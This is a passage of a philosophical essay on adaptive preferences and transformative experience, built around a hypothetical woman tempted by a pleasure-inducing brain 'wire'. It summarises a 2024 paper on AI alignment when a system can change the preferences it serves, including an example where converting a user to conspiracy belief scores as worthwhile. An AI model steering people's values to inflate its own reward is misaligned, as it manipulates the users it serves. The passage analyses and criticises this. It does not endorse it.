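Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) replies to philosophers who dismiss such preferences as irrational. Suppose Ben hoped to be a concert pianist, injured his hand, and came to love teaching. It would be odd to dismiss his love of teaching because an injury caused it. Bruckner argues that an adapted preference is worth pursuing if the person would endorse it on reflection.

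This seems right about Ben, who can remember wanting to perform and compare the two lives. It also fits people who settle for a decent but imperfect world because they know that most runs are worse. It works less well for Ana, because the wire may alter how she reflects as much as what she prefers. Elster's test might work better for her. If she took the wire off for a month and no longer wanted it, her earlier contentment would count for little. If she still wanted it, she might have learned something about bliss, or she might merely be craving it.

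### When the experience changes the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned any other way and also changes what you care about. *Transformative Experience* (2014) uses having a child as an everyday example and becoming a vampire as an imaginary one. In the vampire example, your friends who have become vampires all love it and say you can't understand until you try. But they now have a vampire's preferences, so their enthusiasm is little help in deciding whether you should become one. Paul suggests that you can still sensibly decide whether you want to discover what the new life is like.

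The wire raises the same difficulty. Before Ana tries it, she doesn't know what she is judging, and once she has tried it, she may have lost interest in everything she would compare it with. Endorsement requires both being informed and being able to reflect, and here gaining the first can weaken the second. Former wireheads have experienced life with and without the wire, but, as the patient with the electrode device showed, people who come off a wire don't reliably go back to judging as they did before.

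A good world could also change what people value. After decades without war or poverty, they might care about things that nobody at the starting point had thought of. So the fact that a run changed the people judging it is not by itself a reason to reject it.

### Whose verdict should count

Doctors already have to choose between a patient's earlier and later wishes. A patient may refuse a treatment while well and accept it after severe mental decline, or the reverse. As Toomey, Lewis and colleagues explain, advance decisions rest on the presumption that the earlier wish should prevail if the patient had the capacity to decide at the time, though ethicists dispute this.

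A process meant to satisfy whoever exists at the end can easily succeed by changing who that is. It can fill the world with people kept satisfied by electrodes in their brains, or with people who want only to do nothing all day. One response is to judge outcomes by the values people hold now. This needn't be selfish or rigid, because most people now want later generations to be happy and to change their minds about many things. The proposal holds constant only people's deepest values, including their views about which changes of mind are improvements.

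One objection is that values ought to develop. If people in the year 1200 had fixed the values of every later century, they might have kept serfdom permanently. A defender can answer that they would have rejected serfdom after enough thought, but that answer relies on what an improved version of those people would want. The defender can also imagine human values running in a cycle, with 1,000 years of freedom followed by 1,000 years of slavery and delight in cruelty. Few of us would let that cycle continue just because we think values should change. Nearly everyone wants to rule out some changes in values, so the disagreement is about which ones.

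Appealing to what an idealised version of a person would want also has problems. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, relies on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, so somebody has to decide what those improvements include. For example, the ideal Ana may be hooked if she knows from experience what a wire feels like, but without that experience she isn't fully informed.

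People born after the starting point have no earlier self to consult, and some of them may have grown up on wires. Relying on the earlier verdict would let other people decide for them.

### Eight standards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formally analyzes what happens when the process that serves people's preferences can also change them. It focuses on AI assistants, but the mathematics applies equally to a world that resets.

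They start from a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain in which somebody chooses an action a at each step and a reward function R scores the result. They then add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things. The state of the world and the action determine the chances not only of the next state but also of the next θ. Each θ has its own reward function, so two versions of the same person can score the same event differently. Three of the possible totals over H steps are

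- initial: Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- real-time: Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- final: Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where s is the state of the world. The first uses the person's original values throughout, the second the values they hold at each step, and the third the values they end up with.

If one course of action is best according to every θ the person could reach, it can satisfy all of these standards. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. If each score reflects his preferences at the time, the total becomes positive at the third step, and converting him counts as worthwhile. They add that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, so the mathematics alone can't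 distinguish undesirable influence from a good education.

Suppose Ana scores a year of each kind of life from 0 to 10, and her scores depend on what has happened to her.

| Who is scoring | Ordinary life | On a wire | Building the good world | In the good world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at the start | 5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Ana once on a wire | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Ana after a year of building | 4 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

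She can have ten years of ordinary life, ten years on a wire, or one year of building followed by nine in the good world. Only the last two change her values, and they do so after the first year. The next table applies the eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Standard | What it counts | Ordinary | Wire | Good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each year as Ana scores it at the time | 50 | 91 | 85 | Wire |
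| Final | All years as Ana scores them at the end | 50 | 100 | 87 | Wire |
| Initial | All years as Ana scores them at the start | 50 | 10 | 76 | Good |
| Natural shifts | All years by the values she would have had if left alone | 50 | 10 | 76 | Good |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but nothing may change her values | 50 | Not allowed | Not allowed | Ordinary |
| Myopic | Only the coming year, as she scores it now | 5 | 1 | 4 | Ordinary |
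| Privileged | All years by one version of Ana, chosen in advance | Varies | Varies | Varies | Depends on the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | A course must be at least as good as inaction for every version of Ana | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Good |

Carroll and colleagues propose their own standard, unambiguous desirability. Among the courses it allows, they rule out any course if another is better for one version of Ana and no worse for the rest. This rule selects the good world here because every version of her prefers it to ordinary life. But if Ana on a wire preferred ordinary life, perhaps because wires were easier to get there, the standard would allow only ordinary life. Carroll and colleagues concede that their standard may often permit only inaction.

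The initial standard looks best in this example, but it can give very bad results in others. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants most of all to be a poet but would hate being one. Judged by his initial values, it is right to make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

The results also depend on the time horizon. Under the real-time standard, ordinary life scores highest over one year, and the good world scores highest over two or three. The wire ties with the good world over four years and scores highest over any longer period, because its extra point a year eventually makes up for Ana's dislike of the first year. But a short horizon isn't always safe. Misleading headlines please readers today and annoy them later, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid them.

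Suppose a run has already put Ana on a wire, so that inaction means leaving her there. Under the initial standard, which now starts from her wirehead values, the wire scores 100 and the good world 27. The scores are 100 and 81 under the real-time standard, and 100 and 87 under the final standard. The other standards also keep her on the wire, except the privileged standard, which can take her off only if somebody has decided in advance that her present verdict doesn't count.

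A reset button that anyone can press at any time relies on people's values when they press it, so it shares the weakness of the real-time standard. A designer could instead require Ana's approval both at the start and at the end. This would rule out the wire, which she dislikes at the start, and the life of the unhappy poet, which the poet dislikes at the end, but allow the good world. It would also allow a wire for anyone who wanted one from the beginning, which a hedonist would welcome. And it would rule out improvements that people come to value only after they have happened.

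Resets at least make it possible to consult the earlier Ana, because each one brings her back exactly as she was. But asking her about a finished run requires a reset, which destroys the world she is supposed to approve. If somebody remembers that world, she can judge their description of it, but if she approves, they have to hope that it comes up again. Otherwise she must state her conditions before the run begins, so she again has to describe a good outcome instead of recognising one.
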